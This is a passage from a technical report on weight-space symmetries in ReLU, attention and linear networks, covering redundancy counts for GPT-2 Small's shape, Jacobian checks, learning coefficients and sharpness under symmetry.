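The first inner neuron has a crease at x₁ = 0, but the outer neuron fires only if ReLU(x₁) is greater than 1, so we can move the crease without affecting the output. For example, adding 0.5 to the first neuron's bias and subtracting 0.5 from the outer neuron's bias gives ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + 0.5) − ReLU(x₂) − 1.5), which is the same function. We can add any c ≥ −1 to the first neuron's bias if we subtract c from the outer neuron's bias.

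A discrete change to the weights also leaves f the same. The function ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) − 1) equals f everywhere, although both inner neurons have different incoming weights. At (3, 1), the outer neuron's input is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 in the original formula and 2 − 0 − 1 = 1 in the new one. At (3, −1), it is 3 − 0 − 1 = 2 in the original and 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 in the new one.

Neither change is an architectural symmetry, because moving the crease would change the function if the outer neuron had weights 1 and 1 instead of 1 and −1. But the redundancy depends only on the signs of the outer neuron's weights and bias, so it persists under any sufficiently small change to the weights. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) calls any redundancy beyond permutation and positive scaling a hidden symmetry, and describes several ways it can arise.

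Some deep ReLU networks have no hidden symmetries. *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert, 2020) proved that such networks exist in every architecture whose layers never get wider from input to output. Grigsby and colleagues proved the same for architectures in which every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input. In both cases, these networks fill a region of parameter space with positive volume, so permutations and scalings are the only architectural symmetries. In experiments, Grigsby and colleagues found that a network is more likely to have no hidden symmetries as the input and layers get wider, and less likely as the network gets deeper.

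Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, described the whole fibre for one class of deep networks. These have two hidden layers followed by a linear output layer, and the first hidden layer is no wider than the input. The hidden layers have n₁ and n₂ neurons, with n₁ at least 2. A generic parameter has redundancy beyond permutation and scaling exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

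- Some second-layer neuron has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias. Its inputs are never negative, so it never fires.
- Some second-layer neuron has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias. It always fires and behaves linearly.
- All second-layer neurons hide the same crease. Each has a positive weight from one particular first-layer neuron, and its other weights and its bias are negative.

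The conditions involve only signs, so it is easy to calculate how common they are. In a ball around zero, every pattern of signs takes up the same volume. The share of weight settings with no hidden symmetry is therefore

(1 − 2^(−n₁))^(n₂) − n₁·2^(−n₂(n₁+1)).

This share is 53% for two neurons in each hidden layer and 99.0% for ten. The second figure agrees with Gegenfurtner and colleagues' published bounds of 99.0% and 99.5%. But with ten neurons in the first hidden layer and a thousand in the second, the share falls to 38%, because adding second-layer neurons makes it more likely that at least one is silent or always active. These are shares of weight space, and training may well favour some sign patterns over others.

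Checking each pair of adjacent layers isn't enough to extend the theorem to deeper networks. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct three successive ReLU layers in which the first two together are identifiable, and so are the last two, but all three together are not.

### Completeness for attention

For a single attention layer, the list of symmetries is complete at almost all weights. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) contains an early version of this result, and Tran and colleagues prove it for attention with RoPE. Without RoPE, the theorem requires that all the query, key, value and output matrices have full rank, and that no two heads in the same layer have the same product W_QᵀW_K. If two layers that meet these conditions compute the same function, they have the same number of heads and differ only in the order of the heads and one pair of basis changes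 per head.

The proof depends on the heads being linearly independent. Subtracting one layer from another that computes the same function gives a layer that has all the heads of both and always outputs zero. The softmax makes each head's output a ratio of sums of exponentials, and multiplying by the denominators leaves only sums. Exponentials with different exponents can't cancel each other. For example, no combination of eˣ and e²ˣ is zero for every x unless both coefficients are zero. Every head must therefore cancel against a head with the same attention scores. The scores within one layer all differ, so that head must come from the other layer, and this pairing gives the reordering of the heads. Paired heads must also have the same product W_O W_V, and two ways of writing a matrix as a product of full-rank factors with the same inner width differ only by a change of basis.

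If two heads had the same scores, they would have the same attention weights, and only the sum of their W_O W_V products would matter. One could then move part of one head's output to the other. This degeneracy depends on the particular solution, like that of duplicate neurons.

With RoPE, two heads' score matrices could agree at one distance and not at another, so they have to differ as families over all distances. The position rotations reduce the basis changes for queries and keys to one nonzero complex number per coordinate pair, as derived earlier. Tran and colleagues show that the only remaining symmetries are these query-key changes, the value-output basis changes and the reorderings.

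Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, reach the same groups by a different route and claim to cover the architectures of GPT-2, BERT, LLaMA and Qwen. They assume that the projection matrices have full column rank, along with a condition they call "head-wise attention controllability", presumably that suitable inputs can vary each head's attention pattern separately. The proof has three main parts:

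- A calculation of every infinitesimal symmetry, which gives k² directions for queries and keys and k² for values and outputs in each head of width k.
- A proof that any two equivalent layers have the same attention patterns, apart from the order of the heads.
- A proof that the query-key changes and the value-output changes are independent of each other.

By one count, a transformer with 110 million parameters has over 1.1 million redundant dimensions, which is consistent with van Nierop's figure for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small.

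Wang and Wang also tested pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Transformations from the group preserved the outputs to machine precision, and transformations outside it caused large errors. They take this as empirical support that the group is as large as possible. The preserved outputs are a good check of the algebra, but the large errors are weak evidence that the group is complete, since they show only that the particular transformations tried are not symmetries. Reordering the coordinates of the residual stream is also outside the group, yet Sweeney found that it preserved GPT-2's logits up to rounding error.

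### What the head-wise group leaves out

Wang and Wang write the symmetry group of a whole model as a product of one group for each layer, so each layer can change independently of the others. This product leaves out rotations of the residual stream, because the embedding, every layer and the unembedding have to rotate together. The group is therefore complete only if the stream's coordinates are held fixed. Van Nierop counts these rotations. In a model with RMS norm, a separate unembedding and a stream of width 4,096, they add 8,386,560 dimensions to the symmetry group.

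The group also has two smaller omissions. It contains only invertible matrices and reorderings, so it lacks the translations of the key and value biases in GPT-2's attention layers. It also lacks the shifts along the idle direction after layer norm. The completeness theorem of Tran and colleagues applies to input vectors with any values, but an attention layer that follows a layer norm receives only vectors whose entries sum to zero before the gain. Two weight settings can give the same outputs on all of those vectors and different outputs on others, in which case they count as different functions under the theorem.

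Other papers make narrower claims. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* states that its symmetry group for a transformer block is incomplete, because layer norm adds further symmetries, and leaves the maximal group to future work. Tran and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that they knew of no complete characterisation of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model. The known symmetries therefore give a lower bound on the redundancy of a whole transformer, but no theorem yet shows that they account for all of it.

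### A count for GPT-2 Small's shape

We can still add up the dimensions of the known continuous symmetries. The total below is this report's own calculation and does not come from the papers above. It uses GPT-2 Small's dimensions: 12 layers with 12 heads each, a residual stream of width 768, heads of width 64, 3,072 hidden neurons per MLP, 50,257 tokens and 1,024 learned position vectors. For simplicity, it assumes a separate unembedding, layer norms with gains, and no biases. Two parameter settings compute the same function if they produce the same logits.

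| Source of redundancy | Calculation | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Basis changes in attention heads | 2 × 144 × 64² | 1,179,648 |
| Rotations of the stream that keep the all-ones direction | 767 × 766 / 2 | 293,761 |
| Mean-subtraction shifts in writing matrices | 50,257 + 1,024 + 12 × (768 + 3,072) | 97,361 |
| Idle-direction shifts in reading matrices | 12 × (3 × 768 + 3,072) + 50,257 | 114,769 |
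| Gains that the next matrices can absorb | 25 × 768 | 19,200 |
| Trade between token and position embeddings | 768 − 1 | 767 |
| Total | | 1,705,506 |

In the third row, each column of a writing matrix can shift by its own multiple of the all-ones vector, so the count is the number of columns. In the fourth row, each row of a reading matrix can shift along the idle direction, so the count is the number of rows. The model has 25 layer norms, two per layer and one at the end.

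The last row arises because the stream starts as the sum of a token vector and a position vector. Adding any vector v to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position embedding leaves each sum unchanged. The choice of v gives 768 dimensions, but the third row already counts the one where v is a multiple of the all-ones vector, so only 767 are new.

The model has 162,935,040 weights:

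- 77,194,752 in the embedding and unembedding
- 786,432 in the position vectors
- 84,934,656 in the layers' matrices
- 19,200 in the gains

About 1% of its dimensions are therefore redundant, and 69% of those come from the attention heads. GELU neurons add no redundant dimensions because their only architectural symmetry is reordering, which has no dimensions.

The total depends slightly on the definitions. If only the probabilities have to stay the same, one can also add the same vector to every row of the unembedding. This adds 767 dimensions, not counting one that overlaps with the idle direction. If the constant ε in the layer norms were zero, the stream's overall scale would add one more.

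GPT-2 ties its embedding and unembedding. If the final gains are all different, tying them removes the rotations, the shifts of individual rows and columns in the two embedding matrices, and the freedom in the final gain. With tying, the trade between token and position embeddings adds the same amount to every logit, so it still preserves the probabilities.

### Checking the count with a Jacobian

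A numerical test can show whether a count like this is right. The Jacobian is a matrix with one column for each weight and one row for each output on each test input. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes with one weight. A small change to the weights leaves all the outputs the same, to first order, if the Jacobian maps it to zero. The number of independent changes of this kind is the number of weights minus the Jacobian's rank.

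The encoder and decoder from earlier, with W₁ = [1 2; 0 1] and W₂ = [3 0; 1 1], have eight weights. Their product has four entries, and since both matrices are invertible, adjusting either one can change each entry independently. The Jacobian of the product with respect to the weights therefore has rank 4, which leaves four redundant directions. GL(2) also has dimension 4, so the list is not missing any continuous symmetry at these weights.

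For a transformer, one would use a model small enough that the whole matrix can be computed. One example has a single layer with two heads of width 4, a stream of width 8, 16 hidden GELU neurons, 10 tokens and 5 positions, and otherwise the same design as in the count. It has 736 weights. For this model, the same six rows of the table give 64 + 21 + 39 + 50 + 24 + 7 = 205 redundant dimensions, so if the list is complete, the rank should be 736 − 205 = 531.

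The test goes as follows:

1. Draw the weights at random, including the gains, and use double precision.
2. Compute the Jacobian for enough token sequences that it has many more rows than columns. Add more sequences until the rank stops rising, since too few inputs make the weights look more redundant than they are.
3. Compute the singular values and look for a clear gap between those that are zero up to rounding error and the rest. The rank is the number above the gap.
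4. Compare the number of near-zero singular values with the prediction.

More near-zero values than predicted would mean that the list is missing a continuous symmetry. Fewer would mean that one of the listed changes isn't a symmetry, or that the count includes some direction twice. When the constant ε has its usual size, rescaling the stream changes the outputs only very slightly, so one singular value is tiny but not zero. Setting ε to 0.1 makes this value clearly larger than the other near-zero values, while setting it to zero should produce a 206th zero.

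A single random weight setting is normally enough for this model. GELU, softmax and layer norm with a positive ε are all analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point, so the Jacobian has its highest rank at almost all weights. In ReLU networks, the rank can differ between regions of weight space that have positive volume. Zhao and colleagues report that Grigsby and colleagues (2022), who call the rank the "functional dimension", found that it can vary even between weight settings that compute the same function. A test of a ReLU architecture should therefore use many random settings. The lowest redundancy it finds is an upper limit on the dimension of the architectural symmetries at generic weights.

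The test detects only continuous redundancy near one weight setting. It can't find a permutation or sign flip that is missing from the list, and ruling out a distant setting that computes the same function still requires a proof.

### Why orbits shrink at special weights

The count gives the dimension of a generic orbit. At some weights, part of the group has no effect, and the orbit is smaller. In general, an orbit's dimension is the dimension of the group minus the dimension of the stabiliser, which is the set of group members that leave the weights unchanged.

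For example, if the encoder and decoder are both [1 0; 0 0], the second code coordinate is always zero and the decoder gives it zero weight, so rescaling that coordinate changes neither matrix. The stabiliser has one dimension, and the orbit has three instead of four.

In an attention head of width k, suppose that W_V has rank r and W_O has rank s. An infinitesimal change of basis leaves both matrices unchanged if it is zero on every output of W_V and W_O maps all of its results to zero. Such changes form a space of dimension (k − r)(k − s), so the orbit has that many fewer dimensions than the full k². If both ranks are 60 in a head of width 64, the orbit loses 16 of 4,096 dimensions. If either matrix has full rank, it loses none. If both matrices are zero, the orbit is a single point.

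Discrete orbits also shrink. Three tanh neurons normally have 48 equivalent arrangements, but if two are identical, swapping those two changes nothing, and only 24 different arrangements remain.

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, restrict their analysis to a generic set of weights on which the head-wise group acts "freely", meaning that only the identity leaves a weight setting unchanged. Every orbit in this set therefore has the same dimension as the group.

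A smaller orbit doesn't mean less redundancy. When coincidences in the weights cause part of the symmetry group to leave them unchanged, they usually also allow other weight changes that preserve the network's function. For example, swapping two identical neurons leaves the weights unchanged, but we can continuously shift outgoing weight from one neuron to the other without changing the function. Shahverdi and colleagues describe such weight settings as copies of a smaller network inside the larger one, with some neurons inactive or duplicated.

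The encoder and decoder show the same effect when both are [1 0; 0 0]. The Jacobian's rank falls from 4 to 3, so five directions leave the output unchanged to first order, although the orbit has only three dimensions. The other two directions are changes to the bottom-right entry of each matrix. Either entry can change alone without affecting the product, because the other matrix multiplies it by zero, but changing both at once changes the product. Near this point, the fibre consists of two four-dimensional pieces that cross along the orbit. The Jacobian at such weights therefore gives neither the dimension of the orbit nor that of the fibre.

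## Estimating a model's effective complexity when symmetries are present

A standard formula for choosing between statistical models adds a penalty for every parameter. If a symmetry makes some combinations of weights redundant, the formula penalises parameters that do nothing. Singular learning theory corrects this by replacing the parameter count with the learning coefficient. Architectural symmetries and degeneracies that depend on the solution both lower this coefficient.

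### Where the Gaussian approximation fails

Suppose that a model has N weights, n training examples and an average training loss Lₙ(w), measured as the negative log-probability that the model gives to the data. A Bayesian compares models by their free energy,

F = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw,

where φ is a prior distribution over the weights. The integral is the probability of the training data, averaged over all the weight settings the prior allows, so a low free energy counts in a model's favour.

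The integral is usually too hard to compute. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates it by treating the loss around the best weights as quadratic, which makes the integrand a Gaussian. If the loss rises as c·w² in some direction, that direction contributes a factor of √(π/(nc)) to the integral. This factor shrinks like n^(−1/2), so it adds ½ log n to the free energy. With N such directions, the free energy is about

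nLₙ(w*) + (N/2) log n,

where w* is the best weight setting.

A continuous symmetry makes c zero in some direction, so the factor √(π/(nc)) is infinite. For example, let the two-weight network w₂w₁x learn the function 6x from inputs whose mean square is 1. The squared error is (w₁w₂ − 6)², and its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) at (2, 3) is [18 12; 12 8]. The determinant is 18·8 − 12·12 = 0 because the loss doesn't change along the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 6. The true integral is still finite, but more data doesn't narrow the integrand in that direction, so the direction shouldn't add ½ log n.

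In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) call it a serious mathematical error to apply the BIC to neural networks. A common workaround adds a small constant to the Hessian so that its determinant is not zero. The result is finite, but it depends on the constant and still counts the free direction as a parameter.

Discrete symmetries distort the estimate much less. A network with one layer of ten tanh neurons has 3.7 billion equivalent copies of each solution, which multiply the integral by that factor. This lowers the free energy by 22 regardless of n, so it doesn't affect the log n term.

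### The learning coefficient

Watanabe's theory replaces N/2 with a number that depends on how much room there is for nearly optimal weights. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define a version for a single solution w*. Let L(w) be the loss averaged over the whole data distribution, and let V(t) be the volume of the weights near w* whose loss is less than L(w*) + t. As the tolerance t shrinks to zero,

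V(t) ≈ C·t^λ·(−log t)^(p−1),

where C is a constant, the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and p is a positive integer called the multiplicity. When p is 1, halving a small tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ. It therefore takes λ more bits to specify a region of acceptable weights.

With the loss w₁² + w₂², the acceptable weights form a disc of radius √t and area πt, so λ is 1. With the loss w₁² alone, they form a strip whose width is proportional to √t, so λ is ½. The two-weight network with the zero function as its target has the loss w₁²w₂². Its acceptable weights cover an area of 4√t(1 − ½ log t) within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, so λ is again ½, but the multiplicity is 2 because the two axes cross.

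To get from volume to free energy, note that exp(−nL) is small unless the loss is within about 1/n of its minimum. The integral is therefore roughly exp(−nLₙ(w*)) times V(1/n), which gives

F ≈ nLₙ(w*) + λ log n,

with a smaller correction of −(p − 1) log log n. This is the BIC with 2λ in place of N.

The same calculation shows how free directions lower λ. Suppose that, in suitable coordinates, the loss is a sum of squares c₁w₁² + … + c_(N−k)w_(N−k)², and the other k coordinates don't appear. As Murfet and colleagues show, the volume is then proportional to t^((N−k)/2) divided by the square root of the product of the c's. The coefficient is

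λ = (N − k)/2,

so each free direction lowers it by ½. The curvatures affect only the constant in front, so a flatter valley with the same number of free directions has the same λ.

If the solutions near w* form a k-dimensional set, the model's effective complexity is at most (N − k)/2. For a model of GPT-2 Small's shape, the 1.7 million redundant dimensions counted earlier lower this limit from 81.5 million to 80.6 million. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the effective complexity is at least half the rank of the Hessian.

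A lower λ also means better Bayesian predictions, which average over the posterior distribution (the prior updated on the data). Murfet and colleagues explain that the expected error of these predictions falls as λ/n when the model can represent the true distribution. The error of a single best-fitting network also falls in proportion to 1/n, but the constant is generally larger than λ.

### Eight weights with a coefficient of 2 or 1.5

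The linear network W₂W₁x, where both matrices are 2-by-2, can be trained with squared error to reproduce Bx for a fixed matrix B. It has eight weights, so the BIC would use 8/2 = 4 as the coefficient of log n.

If B has full rank, W₁ and W₂ must be invertible. The earlier Jacobian check found four free directions at such weights, all from GL(2). The loss is quadratic in the other four directions, so λ = (8 − 4)/2 = 2.

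If B is zero, there are more ways to solve the task. W₁ can be any matrix of rank one, which leaves three free dimensions. Each row of W₂ must then be perpendicular to the single direction that W₁ produces, which leaves one free number per row. These solutions form a five-dimensional set, so λ = (8 − 5)/2 = 1.5. A formula by Miki Aoyagi, which Hitchcock and Hoogland restate, gives the same value:

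1. With a target of rank 0, all three widths (input, hidden and output) exceed the rank by 2.
2. The sum of the three excesses is 6, and the sum of their products in pairs is 12.
3. For this case, the formula reduces to 12/2 − 6²/8 = 6 − 4.5 = 1.5.

| Target B | Weights | Dimension of the solution set | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rank | Any solution | 4 | 2 |
| Rank one | Any solution | 4 | 2 |
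| Zero | One matrix invertible, the other zero | 4 | 2 |
| Zero | Neither matrix invertible | 5 | 1.5 |

The drop from 4 to 2 comes from the architecture, since GL(2) acts on the weights whatever the target is. The drop from 2 to 1.5 depends on the solution and occurs only when the target is zero and neither matrix is invertible. GL(2) can't account for this second drop. When both matrices have rank one and their product is zero, the GL(2) orbit has only three dimensions, two fewer than the solution set.

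The Hessian can't replace λ here. When both matrices are zero, every second derivative of the loss is zero, so half the Hessian's rank is 0, but λ is 1.5.

### Are architectural symmetries uninteresting?

Hoogland's reason for finding architectural symmetries uninteresting, in *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, comes from the free energy. For two solutions A and B of the same network,

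F_A − F_B ≈ n(L_A − L_B) + (λ_A − λ_B) log n,

so the posterior trades accuracy against complexity. As n grows, accuracy counts for more, and the posterior can move abruptly from a simple solution to a more accurate one. Hoogland calls such a change a phase transition. Architectural symmetries are the same at both solutions, so only degeneracies that a network can gain or lose could cause such a change.

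The zero target is a good test because its solutions all have the same loss but λ varies among them. As the number of examples n grows, the volume of acceptable weights shrinks like n^(−1.5) near solutions with λ = 1.5 and like n^(−2) near those with λ = 2. With 1,000 examples, the posterior therefore favours the solutions with λ = 1.5 by a factor of about √1000, or 32, ignoring a constant factor that doesn't grow with n. The baseline (N − k)/2 = 2, where k is the dimension of the symmetry group, is the same for both and doesn't affect the comparison, so the argument holds within one architecture.

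The BIC fails when used to compare different architectures. A single 2-by-2 matrix computes the same functions as the two-layer network with half the weights. For a full-rank target, λ is 2 for both networks, so their free energies have the same log n term. But the BIC would penalise the two-layer network by an extra 2 log n, which is 13.8 for 1,000 examples, because it counts the four redundant dimensions of GL(2) as if they made the network more flexible.

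The same problem arises with attention. Rotary position encoding removes 4,032 dimensions of query-key symmetry from a head of width 64 without changing the head's number of weights. Leaving biases aside, this raises the upper limit on λ by 2,016 for each head. A comparison of complexity between models with and without rotary encoding has to allow for this difference.

A more basic doubt about the argument is that the free energy describes a Bayesian posterior, but networks learn by gradient descent. Hoogland calls the missing link between the two the "biggest source of doubt" about the theory.

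### Layer norm and RMS norm

The choice of normalisation layer can also give two architectures with equally many weights different coefficients. Chun proves this for one linear layer trained by squared error to match a fixed "teacher" layer of the same kind. Let W have m rows and d columns, and suppose the inputs span d_s dimensions. Adding to W any matrix that maps every input to zero leaves the loss unchanged. These matrices form a space of m(d − d_s) dimensions, and the loss is quadratic in the remaining m·d_s dimensions, so the coefficient is λ = m·d_s/2.

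Without normalisation, or with RMS norm, d_s = d and λ = md/2. After a layer norm without a gain or bias, the idle direction reduces d_s to d − 1, which lowers λ by m/2, as mentioned earlier. A layer-norm transformer can be rewritten with one fewer coordinate in its stream, so this drop reflects unused weights rather than a simpler solution that training found.

Chun then estimated λ by sampling, using 2,000 examples and five random seeds. With 12 inputs and between two and eight outputs, layer norm lowered the estimates by amounts consistent with m/2, while RMS norm left them nearly unchanged. With four outputs, the drop stayed near 2 as the number of inputs varied from 6 to 18. With ten outputs, the estimator failed. The results clustered near 3 and between 7 and 8, and the median drop was 3.68, compared with the theorem's value of 5.

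A separate experiment on a layer with five inputs and four outputs tested other shapes of data. Inputs on a flat surface through the origin lowered the estimate from 12.05 to 9.94, close to the predicted drop of 2, and inputs on three curved surfaces lowered it by at most 0.14. But the theoretical values for a layer with 20 weights are 10 and 8, not 12 and 10. Four biases would add 2 to both, and elsewhere in the paper the estimates for unconstrained inputs are 10.38 without biases and 12.40 with them. The experiment may therefore have included biases that the paper doesn't mention, which wouldn't change the predicted drop of 2.

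A flat surface with a small bump shows how far an estimate of λ can be from the limit that defines λ. Any bump makes the inputs span all five dimensions, so the true λ should return to its full value. A wide bump of height 1 raised the estimate by 1.32, but a narrow bump of the same height raised it by only 0.10 because few inputs fell on it.

The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, and Chun only conjectures that each normalised layer behaves the same way when all other weights are fixed. The redundant directions carry over to deep networks, as the earlier derivation of the idle direction showed. They lower the upper limit on λ for the whole network, but the exact value could be lower still. Chun also looked for a practical effect on attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention regardless of their content. In preliminary experiments with a small transformer, he found no significant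 difference between the two kinds of normalisation.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody has a practical way to calculate λ exactly for a large nonlinear network. Lau and colleagues estimate it by perturbing the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises. They draw weights near w* with probability proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where β = 1/log n and γ sets the strength of a Gaussian restraint that keeps the samples near w*. The estimate is

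λ̂ = nβ(average of Lₙ over the samples − Lₙ(w*)).

A single direction with loss c·w² shows why this works. Without the restraint, w has variance 1/(2nβc), so the average rise in loss is c times that, or 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives ½, whatever the curvature c. A free direction contributes nothing because moving along it doesn't raise the loss, so N − k quadratic directions and k free ones give a total of (N − k)/2.

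The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights slightly down the mini-batch gradient, pulls them slightly towards w*, and adds random noise whose variance is the step size h.

The true λ is the same for all equivalent versions of a network. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates near w* leaves it unchanged. Such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor between two positive limits, so it can alter the constant in V(t) but not the exponent.

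The estimator doesn't have this property, because the noise and the restraint both depend on ordinary distances between weights. Consider the two-weight network with the function x as its target, so that λ = ½. Across the valley of solutions, the curvature is c = w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). If we treat the valley as straight and use full-batch gradients, we can calculate the two errors separately:

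- **Step size.** With step size h and no restraint, the estimate is 1/(2 − hnβc) instead of ½. If hnβ = 0.01, it is 0.505 at (1, 1) but 1.0 at (10, 0.1). At (20, 0.05), where c is about 400, the steps overshoot further each time and the sampler diverges.
- **Restraint.** With very small steps, the estimate is nβc/(2nβc + γ). A deliberately strong restraint of γ = 4nβ gives 0.25 at (1, 1) and 0.49 at (10, 0.1).

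All parameter settings on an orbit of the symmetry compute the same function. The symmetry's effect cancels when comparing the true λ of models with the same architecture, but it can still distort comparisons of estimated λ if training moves the weights along an orbit.

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested the estimator on small ReLU networks. They divided the weights and biases of one layer by α, multiplied the next layer's weights by α, and varied α over eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed the same up to statistical error, but only because they adjusted the sampler by hand with a preconditioner, a matrix that sets a separate step size for each weight. When a weight shrinks by a factor of α, its noise must shrink by the same factor, so its step size must shrink by a factor of α². Furman and Lau print these factors the other way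 round. Exact invariance would also require rescaling the restraint, which their preconditioner doesn't do. For a trained network, nobody knows the right factors in advance, so the sampler has to learn them.

### Testing samplers on linear networks

Linear networks are well suited to testing such samplers because theory gives their true coefficients. Furman and Lau had already found that plain SGLD's estimates closely matched the theoretical values in linear networks with up to 100 million weights. But they drew the weights at random and compared each estimate with the lowest λ of any solution, which may be lower than the λ of the solution they sampled.

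Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark removes this uncertainty by constructing solutions whose λ is known. They start with matrices of zeros and ones, whose products have ranks that are easy to read off. They then apply a random invertible change of basis to the input, the output and every hidden layer, which makes the weights look realistic without changing λ.

The benchmark has two kinds of solution. "Special" solutions have the lowest λ possible for their target, which Aoyagi's formula gives directly. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested these in networks of roughly 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million weights, with 2 to 40 layers. "Generic" solutions are usually less degenerate, and finding their λ requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which limited these tests to networks of about 10,000 weights.

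One study compared five samplers: SGLD, two adaptive versions (RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD), and two momentum methods (SGHMC and SGNHT). Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but the adaptive versions were accurate over a wider range and varied less between networks. They were also better at ranking networks by λ, which is often what matters when researchers follow a model through training. At the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate on average, many of its runs diverged.

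Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSPropSGLD, partly because its failures are easy to notice. When the step size is too large, its estimates jump far above N/2, the largest possible λ, whereas AdamSGLD's get worse gradually. RMSProp divides each weight's step size by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. If a ReLU rescaling divides a weight by α, its gradient is multiplied by α, so RMSProp divides the step size by α. Cancelling the rescaling would require dividing it by α², so one shouldn't expect RMSProp to be exactly invariant.

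The errors also depended on the type of solution. Plain SGLD's estimates were too low at special solutions but accurate at generic ones, where the adaptive samplers' estimates were too high. Two estimates can therefore differ partly because of the sampler, even within one architecture.

Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried RMSPropSGLD and SGLD on individual attention heads in a four-layer language model. RMSPropSGLD gave more consistent results over training, but there was no known true value to compare them with. Good results on linear networks don't guarantee accuracy on the language model, because λ in a linear network always equals half the number of directions that leave the solution set, and in other networks it can be lower. There is also no general proof that the samplers work. The existing guarantees assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, and linear networks with more than one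 layer exceed it.

Lau and colleagues therefore recommend comparing estimates between models that share as much as possible. When they trained an 18-layer image classifier, higher learning rates and smaller batches gave lower estimates and better test accuracy. They could compare these estimates with each other, but they had no true values to check them against.

### Effective parameters at a chosen tolerance

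Parameter changes that leave the average training loss the same can lower the loss's learning coefficient λ, even if they change the function. Suppose a model has one weight θ and outputs cos θ on one training example and sin θ on another, and both targets are zero. The sum of squared errors is 1 for every θ, so λ is 0, although the outputs change with θ.

Bushnaq and colleagues' behavioural loss avoids this by comparing the outputs with the original network's. In this example it is 1 − cos(θ − θ*), where θ* is the original weight. For small changes this is approximately (θ − θ*)²/2, so λ is ½. In general, λ is at least as high for the behavioural loss as for the training loss. The original weights are always a minimum of the behavioural loss, so it also works on a network whose training stopped early. Architectural symmetries still give free directions in the behavioural loss.

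Bushnaq and colleagues also want to ignore changes to the function that are too small to matter. Instead of letting the tolerance t go to zero, they define

λ(t) = t · d(log V(t))/dt,

which is the slope of log V against log t at a chosen tolerance. The effective parameter count is 2λ(t), calculated from the behavioural loss.

The paper's example is a single weight with loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. The quadratic term is larger when |w| is less than c, so the behaviour changes at a loss of about c⁴. The paper gives c^(1/4), which is far too large. With c = 0.1, λ(t) is 0.26 at a tolerance of 0.01 and 0.495 at a tolerance of one millionth, so the weight counts as about half a parameter at the looser tolerance and as a whole one at the stricter.

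The same thing happens with the scaling symmetries of normalisation layers, which are only approximate because of the constant ε. Each scale counts as a full parameter as the tolerance t goes to zero, but effectively doesn't count at any practical tolerance. An exact symmetry, such as a change of basis inside an attention head, gives directions that don't count at any tolerance.

How to choose the tolerance is an open question. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest basing it on the purpose of the analysis, for example on how much networks trained from different random seeds vary. They also conjecture that a description of the network without any redundancy would need as many parameters as the effective count, and they try to remove some of this redundancy with their Interaction Basis. In the 2-by-2 example, the conjecture fits a full-rank target, since 2λ = 4 and the product W₂W₁ has four entries.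 It fits the zero target less well, since 2λ is 3 at the most degenerate solutions but the zero function needs no parameters to describe.

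## Comparing flatness and gradients, and following training, under symmetry

The sharpness of the loss around a trained solution and the size of the gradient are more common measurements than estimates of the learning coefficient, and they too can differ between equivalent weights. Symmetry also constrains the path the weights take during training.

### Two sharpness values for one function

Suppose the two-weight network learns the function x, with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)². At any solution the Hessian is [2w₂², 2; 2, 2w₁²]. One eigenvalue is zero, for the direction along the orbit, and the other is 2(w₁² + w₂²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). Measured by the largest eigenvalue, the second solution is about fifty times as sharp as the first, although both compute the same function.

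According to a long-standing hypothesis, networks do better on new data when the loss around their weights is flat. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) describes two common measures of sharpness. One is the average rise in loss when random noise perturbs the weights, which is roughly proportional to the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The other is the largest rise within a fixed distance ρ of the weights, which depends on the largest eigenvalue.

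*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Laurent Dinh and colleagues, 2017) used rescaling to challenge the hypothesis that flatter minima generalise better. A ReLU network that generalises well can be rescaled to have arbitrarily high sharpness while still computing the same function, so it generalises equally well. High sharpness alone therefore doesn't imply poor generalisation.

In the two-weight network, rescaling can raise the sharpness without limit but can't lower it below 4, because w₁² + w₂² is never less than 2w₁w₂. When weights feed a batch norm, however, multiplying them by c leaves the loss unchanged and divides the Hessian by c², so a large enough c makes the solution look as flat as one likes.

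*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that flatness has no intrinsic meaning until one removes the symmetry directions. Deleting the zero eigenvalue isn't enough, because the remaining eigenvalues are still 4 and 200. One also has to measure distances between weights differently, which the paper does with a metric derived from the function.

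### Sharpness measures that respect symmetry

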